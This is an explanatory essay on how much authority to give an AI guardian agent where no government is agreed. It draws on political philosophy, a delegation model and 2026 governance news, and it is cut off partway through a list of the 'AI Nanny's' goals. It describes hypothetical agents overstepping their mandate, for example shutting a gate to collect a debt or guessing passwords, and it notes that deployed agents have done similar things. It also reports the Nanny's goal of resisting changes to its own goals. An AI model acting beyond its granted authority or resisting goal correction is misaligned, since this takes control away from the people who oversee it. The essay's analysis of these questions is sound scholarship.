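# How much authority to give an AI agent where no government is agreed

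## The problem of authority where no government is agreed

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as sending messages, spending money, running other software or operating machinery, as well as producing text. Most agents today work for a company or a person under the law of some country, which determines who is responsible for the harm they do. Some agents may have to act where there is no settled governance, meaning that the parties accept no common authority to make rules, judge disputes or enforce outcomes. Political philosophers have long studied people in this condition, which they call the "state of nature". Anyone who builds an agent for it has to decide how much power the agent should have, from just enough to prevent a few grave harms to nearly as much as a government.

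### A guard for a reservoir

Suppose a settlement on a hill and another in the valley below drink from the same reservoir. They share no court, and neither accepts the other's laws. Each worries that the other will drain the reservoir in a dry year or, if things get bad enough, poison it. So their councils appoint an AI agent to guard the reservoir, with cameras, water sensors, an alarm and control of the sluice gates.

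The councils are the agent's principals, which means that it acts on their behalf and they can instruct it or withdraw its authority. The agent's mandate is what the councils authorise it to do for them, with the limits on how it may do it. The scope of the mandate is which harms it covers (poisoning alone, or overdrawing too), which parties it applies to (the two settlements, or anyone who comes near the water), which means it allows (the alarm, the gates, force) and how long it lasts.

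Having two principals already causes trouble. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a purely theoretical paper, requires in its definition of a mandate that the principal can revoke it. If either council can do that alone, a council that plans to poison the water can dismiss the guard the evening before. If both must agree, the guard can stay at its post against the will of one of its principals, and to that settlement it starts to look like a ruler. Ferreira also distinguishes the principal from the owner, who keeps the agent running and can shut it down. If the agent's computers sit on the hill, the hill people have an off switch that the valley people lack, whatever the two councils wrote into the mandate.

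The councils could give the agent any of these powers, in rising order:

1. Observe. The agent records how much each side draws and what is in the water.
2. Warn. It sounds the alarm, or tells both councils that the valley's pumps are running at twice their usual rate.
3. Block an act. It shuts a gate, or parks a machine between the water and a man with a barrel.
4. Disarm. It goes to the storehouse and takes the barrels away.
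5. Punish. It cuts a settlement's ration for a month after an offence.
6. Tax. It takes a share of each settlement's grain or electricity to pay for its own upkeep.
7. Make rules. It decides how much each side may draw, and who may build on the shore.

The order is rough, since a small tax would bother most people less than a search of their storehouse. Even observation alone can do harm, because an attacker on the hill would want a record of how low the valley's tanks are.

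An agent with only the first three powers has a protective mandate, meaning authority only to prevent a short list of serious harms. Disarming and the powers above it are enforcement powers, which give the agent authority to compel others, for example by punishing them, taxing them or imposing rules on them. The case for drawing the line between blocking and disarming is that a block affects only the person attempting the act and ends when the attempt ends. Disarming also affects people who have not attempted anything and may never do so, and it leaves them weaker, including against the guard.

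Many people would draw the line elsewhere. Shutting a gate on somebody is already a kind of compulsion, and a guard that takes its short list of harms seriously will keep finding reasons to expand its authority. It may be unable to stop a fast poison at the water's edge, so it will have reason to seize the barrels while they are still in the storehouse. If it only ever blocks, a poisoner can try again every night without penalty, which is an argument for punishment. A settlement could also shut the guard down by refusing to pay for new batteries when the old ones wear out. "Overdrawing" has no meaning until somebody sets a limit in litres. If the councils set one for normal years and a drought comes, the agent must either choose a new limit, which is making a rule, or give up on that part of its job. The line is probably easier to keep for a harm like poisoning, which a sensor can detect,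 than for one like taking more than a fair share, which depends on what the parties think is fair.

The philosopher Robert Nozick's "minimal state" only protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts, but even it punishes offenders. Some people propose a "night-watchman" AI, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly every task) whose only job would be to keep the peace and prevent a few catastrophic acts. They face the same problem as in the reservoir example, but for the whole planet.

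### Ability, permission and right

The councils also need to distinguish between what the agent can do, what its technical permissions let it do, and what it has a right to do. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* is an early draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an identity-standards body. It separates a system's ability to perform a task from authority, the legitimate right to act. Technical permissions sit between the two. They consist of credentials, digital tokens and access settings, and are always a simplified version of what the principal meant.

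The gate controller at the reservoir obeys any command that carries the agent's digital key, which the councils issued so that the agent could stop a poisoning. If the agent shuts the valley's gate to make the valley repay a debt, the command passes every technical check, but the agent had no right to give it. The agent can also have a right it is unable to use, as when it tries to shut the gate on a poisoner and the gate has rusted open. And it may be able to do things for which it has neither permission nor right, such as guessing the password to the hill's telephone exchange. Deployed agents have already done similar things.

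An agent's rights depend on where its authority came from, so an engineer cannot determine them by testing its abilities or inspecting its permissions. Bucci and Lu hold that no automated system generates authority of its own. A principal who holds the authority has to grant it, and normally grants only part of what it holds. The hill council therefore cannot give the agent a right to search houses in the valley, because the council never had that right. The valley council perhaps can, if the people in those houses accept its authority.

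In a further version of the example, herders bring their animals to the reservoir every spring. They never appointed the agent and cannot dismiss it. They could easily foul the water, and a closed gate could kill their herd. No chain of delegation runs from the herders to the agent, yet it has as much power over them as over anyone else.

The councils have at least three ways to fill the gap, all of them awkward. They could invite the herders in as a third principal, but the herders may refuse or demand something in return, and a different group may come next year. They could argue that the guard benefits the herders, who would therefore agree if asked, but a conqueror could make the same argument. Or they could claim that each settlement may defend its own water against anybody, and that the agent is only doing this for them. Self-defence looks like the best justification for a narrow mandate,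 because nobody needs an attacker's consent to stop an attack. But it covers only what the settlements could rightfully do themselves, and it fails if the herders were using the water first.

### Hobbes and Locke

People can hand over only the rights they already have, so a good deal depends on what they have a right to do before there is any government. The two best-known accounts of those rights come from seventeenth-century England.

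Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal in strength, since the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. Nobody is safe, so striking first can make sense even for someone who would prefer a quiet life. Without law, everyone has a right to do whatever they judge necessary to stay alive, and nothing they do counts as unjust. Hobbes called this condition war, meaning a standing readiness to fight more than actual battle. People have reason to seek peace and can make agreements, but without a common power that everybody fears, whoever keeps their side first has no assurance that the other will follow. The two settlements might agree on sensible shares of the water, but the agreement would last only until one of them gained by breaking it. An agent that can only observe and warn does nothing about this. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign with nearly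 unlimited authority, at the top of the ladder.

John Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), thought that reason is a law that holds even where there is no government, and that it forbids harming another person's life, health, liberty or possessions. Everyone may punish those who break it, as far as is needed to deter and repair harm. On this view the settlements can delegate a right to enforce this law to the agent, even against herders who signed nothing. But people are bad judges in their own cases, because they favour themselves and their friends and punish others too harshly. Locke said the state of nature lacks three things: a settled and known law, a known and impartial judge, and a power to carry out the judgment. An agent that controls the gates supplies the third. If the councils don't provide the first two, the agent will end up supplying those as well, even if nobody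 intended it.

A very capable AI also need not fit Hobbes's starting assumption that people are roughly equal in power. A guard that nobody can overpower might well end the settlements' fear of each other, but give them both a reason to fear the guard. Locke made much the same complaint about absolute monarchs, comparing people who set one up for protection from each other to people who escape polecats and foxes by handing themselves over to a lion.

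### Where the problem arises

Hobbes's own example is the relations between states. He compared kings, who have no power above them, to gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on each other. Treaties and the United Nations have eased this standoff a little, but no court can force a great power to comply. An AI agent watching over an arms treaty between two such powers would be in the same position as the reservoir guard.

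A newer setting is the open network, where agents from different countries meet, bargain and sometimes attack. Many laws apply there, but the parties have no common law and often cannot trace an agent back to its principal. Costa Rica, in a United Nations transcript, called for arrangements that connect "identities, mandates, and chains of responsibility" across borders. The Prime Minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, discussed a hypothetical agent that hacks a Barbadian bank. According to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*, she wanted to hold the laboratory behind the model accountable, and agreed that a government should be able to cut off access to the model in an emergency. With that power, Barbados could block access, but it would need another state's cooperation to make a foreign laboratory pay.

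The third setting is future space settlements. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory beyond Earth. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a guard there could not wait for instructions from Earth in an emergency. The guard's makers would write its mandate before most of the people under it existed, so the settlers' children would be in the herders' position from birth.

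### World governance of AI in late 2026

The companies and states that build AI agents have no common government over them either. Of the three things Locke said people lack without a government, the world has some proposals for a known law and a request for an impartial judge, but nobody could enforce a judgment against the United States or China.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to establish by next year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. UA.News reported that the framework would include coordinated testing, minimum transparency requirements and independent evaluation of the most advanced models. The summit did not aim to produce a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's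 Romanian report, *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*.

Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut down their systems when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The shutdown pledge concerns an owner's power in Ferreira's sense, because each company promises to shut down its own systems and gives no one else the power to do so. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

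The Call is also voluntary. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the Call's contents but said that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". By the Barbados summit, President Macron of France counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories. He also argued that companies should have to accept the principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Excluding companies that refused would be a way to enforce the principles, if enough large markets took part.

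The United States and China, the two states that matter most, hold very different public positions on governing AI. In September, 20 countries asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on the same day President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. China has argued at the UN for restrictions and close cooperation, but like the United States it did not join the September statement (Gulf News, *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*).

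The United States and China do deal with each other directly, and in September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and President Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. These are the kind of agreements Hobbes described, in which no common power holds the parties to their word and each side keeps it for as long as it suits.

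UN members disagree even about who should host international talks on AI. On 25 November a General Assembly committee approved, by 79 votes to 57 and over American and European objections, a Russian draft resolution that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. There were 47 abstentions according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) and 42 according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

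## Theoretical arguments for narrower and wider mandates

Hobbes and Locke both thought that people without a government should agree to set one up. The two settlements at the reservoir have agreed on very little, and the herders have agreed on nothing, so it matters whether a protector can rightfully gain power over people who never consented to it. Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that it can, as long as it sticks to protecting people and compensates some of those it restrains.

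### Nozick's route to the minimal state

Nozick starts with Locke's rights to life, liberty and property, and treats them as "side constraints", limits on what anybody may do, however good the purpose. Suppose a mob is burning down part of a town, and punishing a man known to be innocent would calm it. Someone trying to minimise rights violations would punish him, but Nozick says nobody may. A guard with a mandate to minimise poisonings would behave on most days like a guard with a mandate to poison nobody and stop those who try, but only the first would poison one family to frighten off five poisoners.

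Without a government, people would first form groups to defend each other. Every member would always be on call, and a quarrelsome member could draw all the others into their disputes. Some people would therefore start selling protection, and most customers would prefer a firm that finds out who is in the right before it fights.

Nozick considers three outcomes when clients of two protection firms quarrel and the firms reach different verdicts. One firm may keep winning the fights, so that the loser's clients desert it. Each firm may win near its own headquarters, so that people move or switch firms until each firm has a territory. Or the firms may be evenly matched and agree to obey a common court to avoid the expense of frequent battles. In every case nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system of enforcement, the "dominant protective association". Protection differs from most products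 because its worth depends on how strong other people's protectors are. A second-best car still gets its owner to work, but customers leave the weaker protection firm, which makes it weaker still.

The dominant association is not yet a state, because it protects only paying clients and independents alongside it still enforce their own rights by their own methods. Suppose an independent reads tea leaves to work out who stole his sheep, then comes to punish one of the association's clients. Nozick thinks the association may stop him, because anyone may resist punishment by a method that is unreliable or unfair, or whose reliability they have had no chance to check, and the clients have handed this right to the association. The independents have the same right against the association, but the association is stronger, so its opinion of what counts as reliable prevails. Nozick calls this a de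 facto monopoly, because it rests on strength and the association claims no special right to it. The association is now an "ultraminimal state", which controls all use of force except immediate self-defence but still protects only its clients.

The last step uses what Nozick calls the principle of compensation. If you forbid people to do something that risks harming others, and the ban leaves them at a disadvantage compared with everyone else, you must compensate them for that disadvantage. Nozick had in mind cases like banning someone with epilepsy from driving. The philosopher Eric Mack, in an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, gives the example of a dead tree on a neighbour's land with a 10% chance of falling on your house in a storm. The risk may be too small to make the neighbour pay for removing the tree, but too large for you to have to accept. So you may insist on its removal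 if you pay some or all of the cost.

The independents are in the same position as the neighbour. The association has forbidden them to enforce their rights against its clients, which leaves some of them defenceless, so it owes them protection against those clients, free or at a discount. Once it provides this, it protects nearly everyone in its territory and has become the "minimal state", the night-watchman state of classical liberal theory. The paying clients' fees go up, but Nozick denies that this redistributes wealth, because the clients are paying for a restriction that the association imposed for their safety.

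According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, the association may suppress outlaws and the very reckless without compensation, but it must compensate moderately risky enforcers if the ban disadvantages them. It has no grounds to object to rivals about as careful as itself. Even so, Mack reads Nozick as letting it demand to inspect these rivals' methods and ban them if they refuse, which turns them into something like branch offices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that Nozick never says what the association owes a perfectly reliable rival that it shuts down for failing to prove its reliability.

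### What a protector has to control

If Nozick is right, even a narrow mandate to protect people gives an AI agent some kind of monopoly on force, because the agent cannot protect people from force without controlling who else uses it. Suppose some valley farmers form a militia and start seizing hill people who are rumoured to be planning to poison the water. To protect the hill people, the agent has to stop the militia, which means deciding what evidence is good enough to hold someone. The agent then has a judge's power, even though its mandate does not mention courts or policing.

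The extent of an agent's monopoly on force depends on the scope of its mandate. Nozick's protective association stays out of quarrels among non-clients. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, quotes his defence of this, that an ordinary state could also leave a dispute alone if everyone involved wanted it to. An agent that guards two settlements can therefore let herders outside them settle their own feuds, but one that guards the whole planet has no non-clients to leave alone.

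How much the guard must intervene also depends on its list of harms. A guard that prevents only mass poisoning can ignore a militia that beats up suspects, but it has to stop one that threatens to poison the hill's tanks in revenge. It also has to stop anyone who could disable it. There may be no one like that at first, but as other people's machines improve, the guard will have reason to supervise more and more of them, even if the councils never add a harm to the list.

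Nozick's argument also offers another way of dealing with the herders. If the guard shuts the gate on them because they might foul the water, it owes them compensation, such as a trough further down the valley, and protection from the settlements. An agent that started with two principals would then also have duties to the herders, who are not its principals. One problem, as Warren notes, is that Nozick seems to count a fair offer as enough even when the other side refuses it, so the guard could keep the gate shut even if the herders turned down the trough.

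### Rothbard's objection

A long conversation with the economist Murray Rothbard in the 1960s got Nozick interested in the problem, but Rothbard thought Nozick's solution failed. His reply, *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, is available from Mises Daily. Rothbard accepted natural rights, as Nozick did, so he held that a firm that bars honest rivals commits aggression against them and everyone who would have hired them. Roy Childs, a younger anarchist, had already put the problem as a dilemma in a 1969 letter to the novelist Ayn Rand, which Warren recounts. When a competitor opens for business, the minimal state either shuts it down and so starts the violence, or leaves it alone and so is one firm among several, not a state.

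Rothbard objected most strongly to using force against people merely because their actions are risky. People commit more crimes and cause more accidents when drunk, so under Nozick's principle the state could apparently ban alcohol and compensate drinkers with free grape juice. Rothbard saw no stopping point between this and a totalitarian state. His own rule allowed force only against a person engaged in an overt act of aggression.

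Warren thinks the best reply is that everyone who defends himself acts on probabilities, since a burglar's gun may be a toy or unloaded. On that view, Nozick and Rothbard differ only about how much risk people must put up with. Warren rejects this reply for two reasons. Nozick lets the association act even when it doesn't know how risky a method is, which gives it very wide latitude. Also, a robber breaking into a house differs in kind from several known robbers meeting for pizza, although both make a robbery more likely.

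This line works well for robbers, but less well for the harms people would most want a powerful guard to prevent. Warren concedes in a footnote that it would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. Someone who grows a lethal virus in a badly sealed laboratory is not attacking anybody, and once the virus is out it may be too late to act. Some natural-rights theorists make an exception for imminent catastrophe (Warren imagines a Professor Evil with a machine that can destroy reality), and Nozick left the question open. This exception is probably the best basis this debate offers for a narrow mandate, because it allows force against a few extreme dangers without a general licence to act on fear. The guard would still have to judge when a danger is imminent, and a cautious guard will make that judgment early.

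The compensation principle also has problems. Rothbard argued that if I break into your house and smash your furniture, paying you afterwards doesn't make it permissible, and that no outsider can measure what the loss was worth to you. Childs complained that people who lose their choice of protector get the state itself as compensation, whether they want it or not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the flaw in Nozick's argument with a legal distinction. A "property rule" lets an owner refuse to part with something at any price, while a "liability rule" lets others take it if they pay fair damages. Nozick's case against the anarchists requires that only a liability rule protect people's right to enforce justice. But if rights in general are protected that way, the state may also tax people without their consent and compensate them with protection. Nozick thought his minimal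 state would live on fees, not taxes. Since the principle he used to justify the state's monopoly would also allow taxation, anyone who relies on it to give an agent a narrow mandate will need some other reason to keep that mandate narrow.

Another question is who restrains the monopolist. Childs pointed out that it judges every dispute about its own powers, and that without competitors it will probably grow careless, since careful procedures cost money. Mack, who is much more sympathetic to Nozick, also finds no constitution, voters or separation of powers in the minimal state. It is a company with customers, and it may use force to close down its competitors.

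Rothbard's alternative is many protection firms that agree to take their disputes to arbitrators. He denied that a dominant firm would emerge, citing more than 23,000 professional arbitrators in the United States and the competing courts at the medieval trade fairs of Champagne. Childs argued that a new firm could copy the minimal state's procedures exactly and so would be no riskier. With software, the valley could do this by running an identical copy of the guard on its own computers. The hill people could hardly call the copy's methods unreliable, but they might well worry that the valley could alter it or switch it off.

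If Rothbard is right, protection doesn't strictly require a monopoly. But his firms keep each other in check because they accept common arbitrators and a basic legal code. Where there is no settled governance, the parties lack both, and a guard facing rivals who won't arbitrate is back in the position Nozick describes. Warren concludes that the moral argument for banning rivals fails, and that a dominant association could arise without violating rights, though he doubts that it would. That doubt matters less for an AI guard, because somebody would have to build one on purpose, but the moral objection applies in full.

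### Buchanan's referee

The economist James Buchanan started from a bargain instead of natural rights. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagined two people who stop raiding each other and agree on who owns what. If both keep the agreement, one gets a benefit of 19 and the other 7. If both break it, they get 9 and 2. But the first can get 22 by breaking it while the other keeps it, and the second can get 11 the same way. With two people, the agreement may hold because each knows that the other will retaliate. In a large group, one person's cheating hardly affects what the others do. Many will therefore cheat, which gives everyone a reason to appoint an enforcer beforehand.

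Buchanan called this enforcer the "protective state" and compared it to a referee for two boys playing marbles. The boys divide the marbles and choose the rules, and the referee only finds out whether somebody has broken them. The "productive state" supplies public goods, such as a lighthouse, and decides who pays for them. These decisions involve weighing costs against benefits, so the people affected need a way to choose together, such as a legislature. According to Econlib's summary, Buchanan's social contract has to set limits on the protective state and decision-making rules for the productive one. Econlib adds that people who are better at predation than production might need buying off before they agree to anything.

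Buchanan's distinction gives a fairly clear test of what an agent without voters may do. It can settle questions of fact under rules that the parties have already agreed, such as whether the hill drew more than its thousand litres. It should not decide whether to build a second dam, because that depends on how much the settlements care about fish, farmland and their grandchildren. The strongest argument for a wider mandate is that a second dam might end the quarrel over water altogether, while an agent without authority to build one can only go on policing the shortage.

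In practice the referee has to interpret the rules, and Buchanan complained that judges had taken to rewriting them. *The Protective State*, a paper on his theory, identifies five ways in which a purely protective state can come to threaten liberty:

- it interprets its powers in an open-ended system;
- its institutions change while staying within their formal constraints;
- power becomes centralised;
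- people acquire skills that make coercion easier;
- the state acquires equipment that does the same.

The paper argues that all five arise from the state's legitimate work. An AI guard would be at least as exposed to them, because the cameras it installs to look for poison also show who visits whom, and a model that has learned to predict poisonings can probably learn to predict protests.

Buchanan wondered whether machines could do the enforcing, since a human enforcer always has his own interests. His example was a television set that explodes if a thief carries it off. He thought such a device would never do more than its makers had programmed, but that modern opinion would not tolerate it and a court would probably make the owner compensate the thief. Unlike the television, an AI agent could tell a thief from a removal man, but it would have to use judgement to do so, and its makers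 could no longer be sure that it would do only what they intended.

### How much discretion to give a biased agent

Economists have modelled how much judgement a principal should leave to an agent whose aims differ from its own. Bengt Holmström posed the problem in the 1970s, Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano solved the version below in 1991, and Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek showed in 2008 when similar solutions hold more generally. The principal cannot observe the situation or pay the agent to behave, so it can only choose which actions to permit.

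We can treat the two councils as a single principal for now. The guard sees how serious a threat is, s, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. It then chooses how forcefully to respond, a. The councils want a to equal s, and their loss is the squared error, (a − s)². The guard prefers a response of s + b, so a guard with b = 0.1 would respond at 0.6 to a threat for which the councils would want 0.5.

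Suppose the councils forbid any response above a cap, c. For threats below c − b the guard does as it likes and overshoots by b, at a loss of b². For anything more serious it goes up to the cap and stops, at a loss of (c − s)². Averaging over all threats gives an expected loss of

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3.

As the councils raise the cap c, the loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². This rate is negative when c is below 1 − b and positive when c is above it, so the loss is smallest at c = 1 − b, where it equals b² − 4b³/3.

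The result makes sense because the guard's response at the cap is right on average. The guard is at the cap for threats from 1 − 2b to 1, and the average of these is 1 − b.

More complicated rules do worse. If the councils forbid a band of actions in the middle, the guard picks whichever edge is closer to the action it would otherwise have taken. It still overshoots by b on average, but the overshoot varies more, so a band of width w adds w³/12 to the expected loss. Requiring a minimum response doesn't help either, because this guard already does too much.

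The councils could also allow no discretion and fix the response at 0.5, for a loss of 1/12, or about 0.0833. With full discretion, the loss is b².

| Bias b | Best cap | Threats at which the cap binds | Loss with cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with no discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 40% | 0.0293 | 0.0400 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 60% | 0.0540 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |
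| 0.4 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.0747 | 0.1600 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

For a slightly misaligned guard, with b = 0.1, the cap makes little difference, but a fixed response would give the councils nearly ten times the loss they would have with a capped guard. At b = 0.4, full discretion leads to about twice the loss of a fixed response. A capped guard still does better than a fixed response, but only by about a tenth, and at b = 0.5 it does no better. The more an agent's aims differ from its principal's, the less discretion it should have, though a moderately misaligned agent is still worth using because it knows things that its principal does not.

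This assumes that the councils know b, the guard's bias. If they believe it is 0.1 and set the cap at 0.9, but it is really 0.4, their loss is 0.1017, which is worse than if they had allowed no discretion. The opposite mistake, a cap of 0.6 on a guard with a bias of 0.1, gives a loss of 0.0267. Compared with the best cap for each guard, the loose cap adds 0.027 to the loss and the tight one adds 0.018. If both biases are equally likely, the best cap is about 0.71, slightly tighter than 0.75, the midpoint of the two caps. In this model, then, uncertainty about an agent's aims is a reason for only a slightly narrower mandate.

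There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers. The model assumes that the guard obeys the cap, which a very capable AI might not do. It assumes that misalignment means doing somewhat too much of the right thing, but a guard could stay under the cap and still do something wrong, such as shutting the valley's gate to collect a debt. It also treats an error of a given size as equally bad whether the guard does too much or too little, and at every level of threat. With b = 0.4, the guard's response to the worst possible threat falls 0.4 short. If that threat is the death of everyone in the valley, the councils will want a much higher cap for that one case, and will have to find some other way to control how the guard uses it. They also cannot list every case in advance, a problem economists study as incomplete contracts.

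Above all, the model leaves out people who are not principals. It minimises the councils' loss, so harm to the herders counts only if the councils care about it. Suppose that each unit of force harms the herders by an amount h, so that the total loss is (a − s)² + ha. By the same calculation, the best cap is then 1 − b − h. With b = 0.1 and h = 0.2, the best cap for everyone together is 0.7, while the councils alone would choose 0.9.

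Even an unbiased guard, which does exactly what the councils want, should have a cap of 0.8 for the herders' sake, though the councils would see no point in it. Perfect alignment with the principals therefore doesn't justify an unlimited mandate when the agent can also affect other people. If the herders benefit from the guard's protection, h is negative and the best cap is higher than the one the councils would pick.

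### Punishing or preventing

The cap limits how strongly the guard may respond, but the councils also have to decide whether it should punish people after they have done harm or step in beforehand.

Gary Becker's economic model of crime (1968) gives a simple condition for when punishment deters. If p is the probability of punishment, F the penalty and g the gain from the offence, an offender who weighs up the odds will hold back when

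p × F > g.

Suppose people on the hill could gain 100 tankers of water by overdrawing, and the penalty is a cut of 500 tankers. To deter them, the guard needs to catch more than one offence in five, which it can do by reading the meters on one day in four, chosen at random. If that is still too much monitoring, the councils can raise the penalty and inspect less.

Deterrence by punishment fails when the guard cannot reach the offender afterwards. The herders may be over the mountains before anyone falls ill, and some attackers expect to die in the attack. An AI agent with copies on other people's computers may lose little when the guard shuts one copy down. Between stars, distance alone could put an offender out of reach for years. If the chance of punishment, p, is 1%, deterring the same gain of 100 tankers would take a penalty of more than 10,000 tankers, and the hill may not have that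 much water. The guard could punish the offender's family or whole settlement instead, but Nozick's side constraints forbid punishing innocent people.

Irreversible harm is a problem even when the guard can reach everybody. Deterrence never prevents every offence, because some people misjudge the risk of punishment or don't care about it. If the hill sometimes takes too much water, the guard can make it give the water back. But if the threat of punishment deters 99 out of 100 would-be poisoners, the hundredth can still kill the people in the valley. Nozick recognised a similar limit to compensation. He argued that nobody can compensate a person for being killed, so killing cannot be allowed on the condition that the offender compensates the victim.

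The guard has to stop a harm like poisoning before it happens. This requires far more surveillance than deterring overdrawing, for which checking meters on one day in four was enough, because a poisoner needs only one unwatched night. The mandate still looks narrower on the reservoir's ladder of powers, since blocking an act ranks below punishing it.

Most of the people the guard watches will be harmless. Suppose 10,000 people visit the shore in a year and one carries poison. With a sensor that detects 99% of poison and wrongly flags 1% of harmless visitors, the guard will probably catch the poisoner, but it will also stop about 100 innocent people. Under Nozick's principle, it may owe some of them compensation. If the guard must also search storehouses and workshops, it will find plenty of ordinary work that resembles preparation for an attack and raise many more false alarms. Rothbard's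 worry that there is no stopping point is hardest to dismiss here, because at each stage the guard has a sensible reason to look for threats a little earlier.

If a guard can only block attempts and each has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is nearly 10%. Even a small penalty can discourage repeated attempts. A poisoner who values success at 1,000 expects to gain 10 from each attempt, so a penalty of just over 10 for every failure is enough to deter him, provided that the guard can reach him and he cares about the penalty. Adding a modest power to punish attempts could therefore spare the settlements a good deal of surveillance, although it moves the guard two rungs up the ladder.

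Prevention can stay fairly narrow when the harm depends on something rare. If a poison is only strong enough to matter when made with one mineral, and that mineral comes from a single mine, the guard can watch the mine and leave the storehouses alone. If anyone could make the poison from kitchen supplies, the guard would have to watch people's kitchens. Nuclear inspectors rely on this kind of scarcity when they track enriched uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and which few people need.

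## Proposals for an AI limited to keeping the peace on Earth

Thousands of laboratories and companies may one day have the equipment to make a dangerous virus or a dangerous AI. Several writers have concluded that one very powerful AI should then protect everyone. They all wanted it to leave most of life alone, but they disagreed widely about what protecting people involves.

### The Sysop

By March 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was arguing on a mailing list about an AI he called the Sysop. The name is short for "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer and can override its users.

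His fullest account is in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length work on "Friendly AI", his term for AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them. He imagined a superintelligence, the Sysop, acting as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system, at a time when many people might live as software. People could do as they liked with the matter they owned, but someone who tried to turn his share into a laser aimed at your house would get an "illegal operation" error. The Sysop would also step in if anyone created a conscious being and abused it, even on a home computer.

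Yudkowsky expected a single guard because he saw two dangers in every new superintelligence founding its own independent community. Most communities would be decent, but he compared the process to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up. If each newcomer has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor among the first hundred is 63%. Where attack is easier than defence, one may be enough to destroy nearly everybody else. Where defence is easier, the decent communities survive, but a cruel one can torture trillions of its inhabitants and nobody outside can stop it.

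Preventing torture as well as war makes the job much bigger, because the AI has to see into every computer as well as watch weapons. On the reservoir's ladder of powers, the Sysop would mostly observe and block, since a laser that never forms leaves nobody to disarm or punish. But Yudkowsky also speculated that each of the six billion people then alive might receive an equal share of the solar system, and that anyone who wanted to create a new person might first have to hand over enough computing power for that person to live on. These rules about property and reproduction are at the top of the ladder.

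In March 2001, Jim Fehlinger asked what would happen if the Sysop changed for the worse over the ages, and whether people could leave it behind. Yudkowsky replied, in a thread called "Sysop vs. Liberty", that nobody would program an AI to be a Sysop. He said a Friendly superintelligence would take on the role if it decided that this was the best way to be Friendly, and would give up the role if it changed its mind. He allowed for people to escape in a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone, though he thought such a catastrophe totally implausible and accepted that torture might return among those who left.

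The Sysop therefore has no mandate like the one the two councils gave their guard. No principals can limit its powers or take them back, and everything depends on its own judgement of what is good for people. Several people on the mailing lists disliked this. Samantha Atkins told Yudkowsky in May 2001 that a lot of people were uncomfortable with a Sysop coming to save them all. That August, Anders Sandberg wrote "Stable states are dead states" in reply to someone who had asked what stable alternative there was to a Sysop or total death.

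Yudkowsky replied to another critic in December 2001 that people fear powerful minds because the only ones they know are human. He argued that a superintelligence with no wish to boss anyone about could be as reliable a safeguard as a law of physics. He added that the Sysop was his prediction of what a Friendly AI would choose, and that the AI would make the choice. This is a fair answer to the objection that power always corrupts, provided the AI has the motives he describes, but it doesn't address the objection to being ruled without consent, however kindly.

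### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary AI guardian. He worried about the "Singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence with unpredictable results, and looked for a way to postpone it until people knew how to make it go well. He thought that nobody could halt technology, that ever smaller groups would be able to do more damage, and that human regulators were too slow to keep up. He called his solution odious, but said the same of government, which he also thought necessary.

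The Nanny would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge force of robots. Goertzel gave it seven built-in goals:

- resist changing its own goals;
- resist raising its own intelligence quickly;
- hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers;
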